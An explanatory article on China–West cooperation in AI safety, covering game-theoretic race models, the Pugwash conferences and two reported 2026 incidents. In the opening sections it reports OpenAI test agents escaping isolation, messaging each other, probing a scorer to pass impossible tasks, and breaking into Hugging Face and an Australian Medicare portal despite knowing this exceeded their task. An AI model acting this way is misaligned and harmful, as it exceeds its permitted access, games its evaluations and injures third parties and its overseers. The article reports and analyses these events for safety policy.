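# China-West cooperation on AI safety: scientific exchange, shared standards and the risk of a misaligned system

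## Misaligned AI as a risk that crosses borders

China–West cooperation on AI safety is the exchange of knowledge, techniques and standards between Chinese and Western researchers, companies and governments to prevent grave accidents with advanced AI. It includes joint scientific papers, common tests for new models and talks between officials. Its supporters most fear an accident caused by a misaligned system, which is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not approve. Two incidents in mid-2026 made that definition more concrete. In both, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, entered computer systems without authorisation. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

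### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, in closed environments and with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. Agents in separate test runs found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of servers there and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff connected it to Hugging Face a day later, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July.

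The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received tasks with no solution, and they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway. An early report in Fortune (2026) described a hunt for the test's answers, but METR concluded a month later that the agents mainly sought information about how the scorer worked. The effort was pointless because the agents could already produce the correct answers and OpenAI's scorer lacked the extra check they were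 trying to get around.

These figures are approximate. METR's data is missing some of the agents' activity, and the investigators read more than a thousand very long transcripts using AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR reports that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. These limitations cast little doubt on the central finding, which OpenAI shares, that no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

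OpenAI calls what the agents did "misaligned", and the details mostly support the term. The developers wanted the agents to solve an exercise within set limits, but the agents pursued a passing score by any route that worked. Some of them noted in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their assigned task and then took part in it, so ignorance of the limits cannot fully explain what they did. A system can be misaligned without being malicious, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the events told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

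Three weeks earlier, another internal OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website while working on a research question OpenAI had given it about public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics body. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had refused the agent's requests and that the agent "found a way around those blocks" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had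 reached patient records.

Nobody in Australia noticed the incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after the Hugging Face affair prompted a review of past agent runs. OpenAI wrote to the responsible agency on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the event, using an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days later. When Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

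The Australian case shows most clearly why harm from a misaligned system need not stay in the country that built it. Australia did not have to build, buy or approve the agent to suffer the break-in; it only needed an internet connection. It also depended on a foreign company to tell it about the break-in. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that the law left notification to their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour, but did not publish the review's findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes. Such a law cannot easily compel a developer with no business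 in the country, and it cannot make a developer report what the developer has failed to see. OpenAI had missed several warning signs before July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and one of its teams had watched agents use an improvised message board in late May.

Neither incident did great damage. Australia's deputy prime minister called the effect of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". The case for a global catastrophe rests on an argument about future systems, and people close to the events disagree about it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", as reported in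 Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Both are personal judgements, and two break-ins are too little evidence to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The incidents do show that agents can leave the bounds that their developers set, work together while doing so, and end up on a foreign government's server before anyone at home understands what has happened.

### Misalignment, misuse and conflict

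Discussions of dangerous AI often conflate three risks. Misalignment is the risk that a system acts against its developers' intentions. Misuse is the risk that a system obeys a person who intends harm, such as a criminal or terrorist. Conflict between states is the risk that governments use AI against each other or end up at war because of it. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital could result from any of the three, but each risk needs different remedies, and rival states are more willing to share some of these than others.

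A government that plans to use AI as a weapon has an obvious reason to hide its methods from the other side, but it is much harder to see what a government would gain if a laboratory on its own soil lost control of a system. Misalignment therefore seems more likely than misuse or conflict to give Beijing and Washington a common interest. This section focuses on misalignment and discusses misuse and conflict only where they affect it.

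An accident caused by a misaligned AI system can look like an attack. For five days after Hugging Face announced that an AI system had broken into its network, it did not know whose system it was. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, and its security staff had traced them to an American company, the ministry would have had little reason to assume an accident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks in an interview with the American state broadcaster VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the United States or China would probably trigger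 a warning through the incident channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up.

### Who builds the most capable models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build most of them, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with xAI among the other competitors. China has more developers and less concentration. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese developers include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. Britain's best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind in London, belongs to an American company, and the most prominent independent developer in continental Europe is Mistral, in Paris. Britain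 and the European Union matter to this subject mainly because they test models and make rules.

Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year on the most common measure, which is the time since an American model first performed as well as the best current Chinese model. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from early December 2026, gives six to seven months, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American work so closely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites six to seven months from the research institute Epoch AI and expects that the gap could grow to nine. These estimates may well rest on much the same test data, so their agreement is weaker evidence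 than it appears.

Other measures give different results. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026), an article in the Chinese state press, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Ahmed's late-November figures, from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, are 65 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a shortfall of more than a quarter.

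The measured gap in ability between American and Chinese models depends largely on how hard the test is. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven American and Chinese models build the same online coffee shop, and most of them produced a fully working site. The gap in ability nearly vanished on that task, but El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a price of $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and $4.08 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Harder tests still show a clear gap in ability. A lag in months is probably the more useful figure for safety, because it gives a rough date by which a dangerous ability seen in one country will appear in the other.

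By that estimate, Chinese developers could have systems as capable as OpenAI's July agents early in 2027. The date is uncertain because the estimated lag is for published models, and the model behind most of the July attack was internal. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will "soon reach comparable capabilities". Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China has consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, while participants in the American debate have kept describing it as catching up or even winning.

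Distance also matters less when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, or weights. 80,000 Hours points out that most of the leading Chinese companies, unlike their American competitors, release their best models this way. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero, and the San Francisco start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax in Shanghai.

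When OpenAI understood what its agents had done in July, it could stop the test runs and quarantine the model's weights. A developer can't do this with an open-weight model that thousands of strangers have already copied. If American offices use a Chinese open-weight model, they depend on whatever its developer did or failed to do to make it safe, and Chinese users of American open-weight models are in the same position. So each side has some stake in how well the other trains and tests its models. Open weights are also useful for defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with closed commercial models, their safety restrictions blocked the work, and the company had to turn to an open model, its co-founder Thomas Wolf recounted in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

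### Forms of cooperation and the claim at issue

Writers on international affairs use "cooperation" loosely, and scholars have not settled on one meaning. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a workable set of terms:

- **Coordination** means that several parties agree on aims and pursue them separately. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions for AI without undertaking any joint work.
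- **Collaboration** means joint work towards a shared goal, such as the safety testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together.
- **Cooperation** covers both.

The example of collaboration comes from two close allies, which suggests that joint work is easier between allies than between rivals. Much of what is called cooperation between rivals is at most coordination, and some of it is only talk.

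Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. Track 1 dialogues are between officials, such as the talks on AI that American and Chinese delegations held in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 dialogues involve only private experts. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which scientists from China and the West have issued joint statements. Track 1.5 dialogues include both groups. An example from outside AI is the Xiangshan Forum, a yearly security conference in Beijing that brings together defence officials and scholars. Officials are cautious because they can commit their governments, while private experts can speak more freely but cannot make such commitments.

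The claim at issue is that Chinese and Western researchers, companies and governments can lower the chance of a global catastrophe from a misaligned AI system by talking to each other and by sharing safety techniques and standards. The evidence for and against it lies in particular cases, some from the Cold War and later science, others from AI itself. Four questions apply to every one of them:

1. What did the parties share?
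2. What did it change? A signed statement counts for little here unless some laboratory, ministry or company then acted differently.
3. What did it cost, whether in money, in secrets or in an advantage handed to a rival?
4. What ended or limited it?

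## How exchange between rivals could lower the risk, or raise it

Talks and shared techniques could lower the risk of a catastrophe in at least five ways. Each depends on a different assumption, so one could fail even if the others work. In some mathematical models of races between rival developers, however, certain kinds of exchange make a disaster more likely.

### Five mechanisms and their assumptions

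Exchange lowers the risk most directly by spreading safety techniques. If a developer finds a better way to keep test agents apart, or to notice within minutes that they are exchanging messages, and publishes the method, others can copy it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues more generally that developers who exchange information about risks and remedies can design better safety practices. A country may gain even from giving a rival a technique for free, because an accident in the rival's laboratory could harm the country's own citizens. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing methods that reliably stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, as long as the methods reveal no sensitive information. All this assumes that the technique works on the other side's models, that developers there will use it, and that they won't offset the added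 safety by going faster. It also assumes that the capability externality, the gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research, is small. The size of that gain varies a good deal between research areas.

Exchange could also bring experts in both countries to a common view of the danger, as the Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists tried to do for nuclear weapons. This assumes that experts influence decision-makers, and that decision-makers would choose differently if they thought the danger greater. The second assumption is open to doubt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with a large prize for the winner and a catastrophe that would hit everyone. The harm from the catastrophe enters every player's calculation in the same way and cancels out, so a bigger catastrophe deters nobody. Roughly, a country that expects its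 rival to run the risk anyway gains little protection by holding back.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing companies and reaches a more hopeful result, that a higher hazard makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. The difference seems to be whether one side's restraint can lead the other to hold back too. If it can't, agreement among scientists about the danger may change very little. Racing also makes such agreement harder to reach, because it promotes secrecy and so hinders open debate about the risks, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out.

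So it matters whether each side can learn that the other is cautious too. This reassurance is valuable if both countries would prefer to be careful together and race only for fear of being careful alone, which game theorists call an assurance game. It makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice for each country whatever the other does. The usual argument for racing treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing in part that racing makes the opponent more likely to race as well.

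Some experimental evidence supports the idea that caution is reciprocal. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players' choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, and players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces the two-player game and sets out its rules. A safe choice costs something and moves a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moves the player one and a half steps but adds to the chance of a setback at the end. Whoever is ahead after a hidden number of rounds wins the prize. Only the winner can suffer the setback, so the game shows much more about how people respond to a rival's speed than about how they treat a danger that both share. A further difficulty outside the laboratory is that a government intending to race would also describe itself as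 cautious.

Common tests might make such descriptions easier to check. If a Chinese and an American developer both report that their agents stay inside a closed test environment, the reports are hard to compare unless both developers measured the same thing in the same way. This assumes that both run the test honestly and that the test catches the behaviour that matters, which is far from certain given that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a scorer. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals would trust verification methods more if they had developed them together.

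A common standard also has to bind the right parties. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies that build a general-purpose system and companies that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak standard that binds only the adapters can make the product less safe, while a suitable standard for both works as a commitment that makes the product safer and better. The result applies only loosely to rival states, since they are not a supply chain, but it is a reason to ask who stays outside any common standard.

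Finally, exchange creates contacts before a crisis. Officials who already know whom to call can explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack. This works only if the developer notices the accident and tells its own government, and the foreign official believes the explanation. None of these is guaranteed, as OpenAI's late report of the Medicare break-in showed. Bucknall and colleagues propose cooperating on a shared definition of an "AI incident", which would at least establish when someone ought to call.

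### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Most formal work on the subject builds on a short technical report, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

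A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on precautions. When *μ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping.

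The paper solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it. But its chance of disaster also rises slightly in the one case out of *n* in which it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at *s = μ/(en)*, so the probability of disaster is *1 − μ/(en)*, or zero once *μ* is at least *en*.

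The effects of enmity and of the number of teams follow from that expression. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80% of the time. Halving the enmity between the two teams brings the risk to zero. These percentages don't apply to real laboratories, but it makes sense that the risk rises with enmity and with the number of teams. Teams that hate losing cut more corners, and a team with many competitors has less to lose from recklessness because it probably won't win anyway.

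Suppose now that all teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap *Δ*. The second team can win only if its safety level is at least *Δ* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking gives the second team a payoff of about *s − Δ*, and letting the leader win gives it *(1 − e)s*. These payoffs are equal when the leader's safety has fallen to *Δ/e*, and at that point the second team stops trying to overtake. A leader with a wide gap can therefore be careful and still win. If two bitter rivals are almost level, the leader has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay in front.

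These are the disaster probabilities that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) and importance of skill (*μ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

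In the model, the danger is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak, which is very unlikely when capabilities vary widely. If teams know everybody's capability, a close second is enough to make the winner reckless, however strong both are. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams lower the danger instead of raising it, because a weak team is less likely to come first.

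The model's most important omission for this subject is any safety technique that one team could share with another. Teams can become safer only by slowing down, so the model can't represent the central form of cooperation between China and the West. It also assumes that the race happens once, that the teams can't make agreements, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The authors mention some further simplifications themselves, such as assuming that all teams are equally hostile to each other and that there is no uncertainty about what a given level of precaution achieves.

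### When knowing more about a rival helps

Ten years later, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed one of these assumptions and partly overturned the result about information. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, two states trade safety against performance in the same way, but a lead in performance only raises the probability of winning. The size of the increase depends on a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness. In their formula, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20.

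With this change, public knowledge of capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are nearly level cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In a simulation with high enmity, public information was the more dangerous condition only when *m* was above 6. Below that, a state gained too little from cutting safety even against a close rival, and the benefit of identifying states too far behind to catch up was larger. As in the older model, states that know nothing, even about themselves, are never worse off than states that know only their own capability.

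The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s as an example of dangerous secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built rapidly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The paper's example of dangerous openness is Sputnik, the satellite whose launch in October 1957 showed Washington how strong its competitor was. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

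The missile case fits the theory less well than the authors suggest. The United States learned in 1961 that its estimates had been wrong and still had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance can't explain the whole build-up. The case is also about building more weapons, which is weak evidence of whether anyone took fewer precautions with each one.

Applying the result to AI requires knowing how decisive the AI race is, and nobody does. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that this is hard to quantify. They look instead at how confident politicians and scientists are that research will succeed soon, reasoning that people who expect quick and certain progress will also expect a small lead to decide the race. If so, talk of an imminent and final victory in AI could make openness about capabilities more dangerous, whether or not such a victory is possible.

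One extension of the model, in which the loser's attempts also add to the risk, fits misaligned systems better than the basic version does. This would happen if both states ran dangerous tests before either won. Total risk rises because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and is also exposed to the other's carelessness. This assumption seems more realistic, since the Hugging Face attack happened during testing.

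Even so, the states in the model never choose what to reveal. The authors fix at the start what each side knows, and they treat decisiveness as constant and known to both. They leave voluntary disclosure, spying and agreements to later research, although a government deciding whether to open talks would want to know about them.

### Risk compensation

Neither of these models covers what happens when a dangerous technology becomes safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, and find that safety improvements can raise the total risk. The reason is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made the activity safer. For example, a driver might go faster after fitting better brakes.

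Two players compete to deploy a technology, and each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 that grows by chance over time. In every period a player can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a player a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both players. A player that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely, which gives players a reason to wait. A disaster reduces each player's utility by 1, and losing reduces a player's utility by *e*, which again stands for enmity and is always below 1.

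In one of their calculations, enmity is low (0.3) and one player leads the other by one level. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a risk above roughly 20%, neither player deploys anything while the gap lasts, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, only the laggard waits. Below about 17%, both players deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

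Suppose a shared technique cuts the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16%. Each deployment of that version becomes safer, but players who would have waited now rush to use it, so a disaster becomes more likely overall. Reducing the risk below 16% helps, because the players are already as reckless as they can be. Total risk is lowest when the most powerful version is either very safe or so dangerous that nobody will use it.

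In the model, more enmity between rivals never reduces the total risk and often increases it. But a safety improvement is more likely to help bitter rivals, because they are already willing to deploy dangerous technology. Friendlier rivals are more cautious, so they have more room to become less careful as the technology gets safer. This is a difficulty for supporters of cooperation, because governments may be most willing to share safety research when a small advance does the least good. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back incremental results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on the safety of less powerful versions. They also warn against treating this as an argument for abandoning safety research in general.

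A second finding is that helping a laggard catch up can lower the total risk if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. Such a player gambles on deploying early when it is behind, but on level terms it can compete with a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, catching up raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues had identified closeness between known rivals as the great danger. The results differ largely because, in the later model, knowledge makes each player safer as well as faster, so a player who catches up has less need to gamble.

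The draft's model leaves out the possibility that players work harder to speed up their research or disagree about how dangerous each version is. The draft also reports the least dangerous equilibrium wherever there are several, so real rivals might do worse. It mainly concerns governments that deploy AI, including weapons, for strategic advantage, and a commercial laboratory that tests a model may respond to quite different pressures. The published abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the claim to situations in which competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Developers who already release their most capable systems as soon as possible have little room left to compensate by taking more risk.

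There is little evidence that risk compensation has occurred in AI. *Notes on risk compensation* offers a possible case in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. In the comments, the author later explained that the post was meant to set out the logic of risk compensation, not to claim that it applies in any particular field.

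Another argument is that safety measures can be harmful even if nobody becomes more reckless. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, describes a climber who is certain to fall eventually. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher first, so she falls further. Similarly, a technique that prevents small failures might postpone the first serious one until the system is far more powerful. The argument is valid if failure is certain and the delay achieves nothing else. Both conditions are doubtful for AI, since developers could use the extra time to find a better technique.

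*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a further reason not to generalise from risk compensation. In its model, two companies advance their capabilities while the level that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate. The companies can race, or they can "pace", which means that the leader pauses when it gets too far above the safe level and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, presumably because the pauses are shorter. But racing by both companies remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

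### A worked example

Suppose two hypothetical developers, A and B, have a 10% and a 20% chance respectively of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%.

A now shares a technique that halves B's risk to 10%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe becomes 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the total risk falls to 19%. A's country is safer even though A's own systems are not, which is why a developer or its government might give the technique away.

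Then both developers respond by hurrying. A sees its rival catching up on safety and tests its next model for a shorter time. B decides that it can risk a more ambitious release. If each ends up with a 15% risk, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, so the total risk is 27.75% and almost all of the gain is gone. An observer who looked only at B would still call the exchange a success, because B's risk fell from 20% to 15%, and would miss the risk added by A's shorter testing.

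Compensation has to be quite large to do this much damage. If both developers rose only from 10% to 12%, the total would be about 22.6%, well below the original 28%. The exchange makes things worse only if both go above roughly 15.1%. Evidence that developers hurry a little after a safety advance would therefore not be enough to argue against sharing without some idea of how much they hurry.

The arithmetic also relies on the generous assumption that the risks are independent. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the same kind of formula for several AI systems run by one developer, partly because a developer that sees a system try and fail to do something catastrophic will tighten its controls. Other companies could tighten theirs too, if the developer tells them about its near misses. But sharing can also link the risks harmfully. If A and B rely on the same technique and it has a hidden flaw,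 both may be in more danger than either believes.

### Techniques, capabilities and intentions

The models support sharing safety techniques, with some conditions. A technique is most likely to help if it removes a large part of the danger, or if the recipient already deploys its strongest systems and so cannot easily become more reckless. It is doubtful that a small improvement would help if the recipient has been holding back because of the danger. In that case, it would help to pair the technique with an agreement on how both sides will use it, though none of these models shows how to make such an agreement hold between states.

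The effect of sharing information about capabilities is harder to judge. It can calm a rival that is far behind and alarm one that is close. China's lag of about half a year could count as either, depending on how decisive people believe the race to be. Once rivals are trying to slow down together, secrecy can get in the way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms face a common hazard and a rising safety threshold. Rivals may thus be safer knowing less about each other while they race, but they need to know more once they have an agreement. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race during development but brings instability near the end, when one side might break out, and the paper proposes sharing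 the prize as a remedy.

Telling a rival what one's AI systems can do is different from giving it the means to build them. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. According to the summary of their result in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the leader has a reason to offer this bargain only if the laggard is far enough behind. China and the United States may well be too close in AI for that.

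Sharing intentions comes out best, although the models support it only indirectly. Wherever enmity appears as a parameter, lowering it never raises the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. But enmity in these models means whatever a country loses when its rival wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace this loss to existing rivalry and to the size of the advantage the technology would give. Talks may ease the rivalry but can do little about the advantage. The models also leave out communication between rivals, so they cannot be used to judge when a statement of peaceful intent is credible.

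These kinds of exchange are hard to separate in practice. A scientist who presents a new way of testing agents also reveals something about how capable their laboratory's agents are, and a government that wants to convince others that it is being cautious may have to open its laboratories to prove it. But Armstrong and colleagues noticed that when teams keep their knowledge secret to avoid a dangerous race, they may also destroy the trust they would need to agree on ending it.

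## Cold War scientists, from Pugwash to joint test monitoring

The Cold War provides some evidence on whether talks between scientists from rival countries change what their governments do. American and Soviet scientists met for more than thirty years while their governments aimed nuclear missiles at each other. At first they mainly exchanged arguments, and historians still disagree about how much this achieved. By 1986 they were also running monitoring instruments together near a Soviet nuclear test site, and the effects of that work are somewhat easier to trace.

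### The first Pugwash conference

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein called on scientists of all political persuasions to meet and discuss the danger of thermonuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, Canada. The businessman Cyrus Eaton, a native of the village, paid for the meeting. The organisation's own history, in the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, lists seven participants from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from five other countries, including China.

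However, the conference's hostess, Anne Eaton, wrote to her father at the time that four people had flown in from Moscow (*Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference*, 1957). Scientific Russia lists the fourth as Vladimir Pavlichenko, an administrator at the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The organisation's history presumably counted only the scientists.

Participants came as individuals, not as representatives of governments, and talked in private. At the end they told journalists which subjects they had discussed. Today this would be called a Track 2 dialogue.

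The ideas reached governments mainly through the participants. Many advised their governments on weapons, held senior posts in national academies, or were former or future high officials. Pugwash also sent out newsletters and reports, but according to its history, personal contact was the most direct route. Such a conference could have little influence unless leaders would listen to its participants.

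Pugwash claims "useful background roles" in preparing a series of treaties, from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. This is Pugwash's own account of its success, and most of it is hard to test. Scholars have looked most closely at the group's part in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

### The argument against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile destroys an incoming nuclear missile in flight. Some American scientists came to believe that this defensive weapon would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. If one side built a national missile defence, the other's cheapest response would be to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it. Missile defences would also give each side more reason to strike first in a crisis, because the attacker would then have to defend only against the missiles that survived its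 strike.

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two small defensive systems, reduced to one in 1974, and so ruled out a national shield. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rani breaks the claim about Pugwash into four steps: American scientists became worried about missile defences, they convinced Soviet scientists, the Soviet scientists told their leaders, and the leaders accepted limits as a result.

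The evidence for the first two steps is good. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of that year. Two Americans who knew him before and after this change credited informal meetings in between. At a meeting, someone Soviet scientists had come to trust could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, whereas the American articles they could read on the subject dealt with American interests.

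It is much less clear what the scientists then told the Soviet leadership, because there is very little record of it. Participants had personal and institutional links to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to his prime minister. At a conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a military official in the same delegation argued against them, and the leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a related Soviet-American study group. So the leaders probably knew the case for limits, but they may not have believed it.

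Rani takes much of this evidence from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* used Russian archives and interviews to study peace movements that crossed the Iron Curtain. He concludes that these movements were at times crucial in encouraging moderate Soviet policies, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. The archives contained less than he had hoped, according to notes of a conversation with him in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Physics Today's review of *Unarmed Forces* points out that officials in both countries also tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

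Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, describes a different route in *The emergence of cooperation*. He attributes the treaty's ideas to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with a shared theory of how nuclear war might start and how to prevent it. They developed the theory in the United States, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and it spread to the Soviet Union. Experts matter a great deal in this account too, but if Adler is right, Soviet leaders could have learned the argument from American negotiators even if no Soviet scientist had gone to Pugwash. Rani accepts that they would have heard it from American officials anyway.

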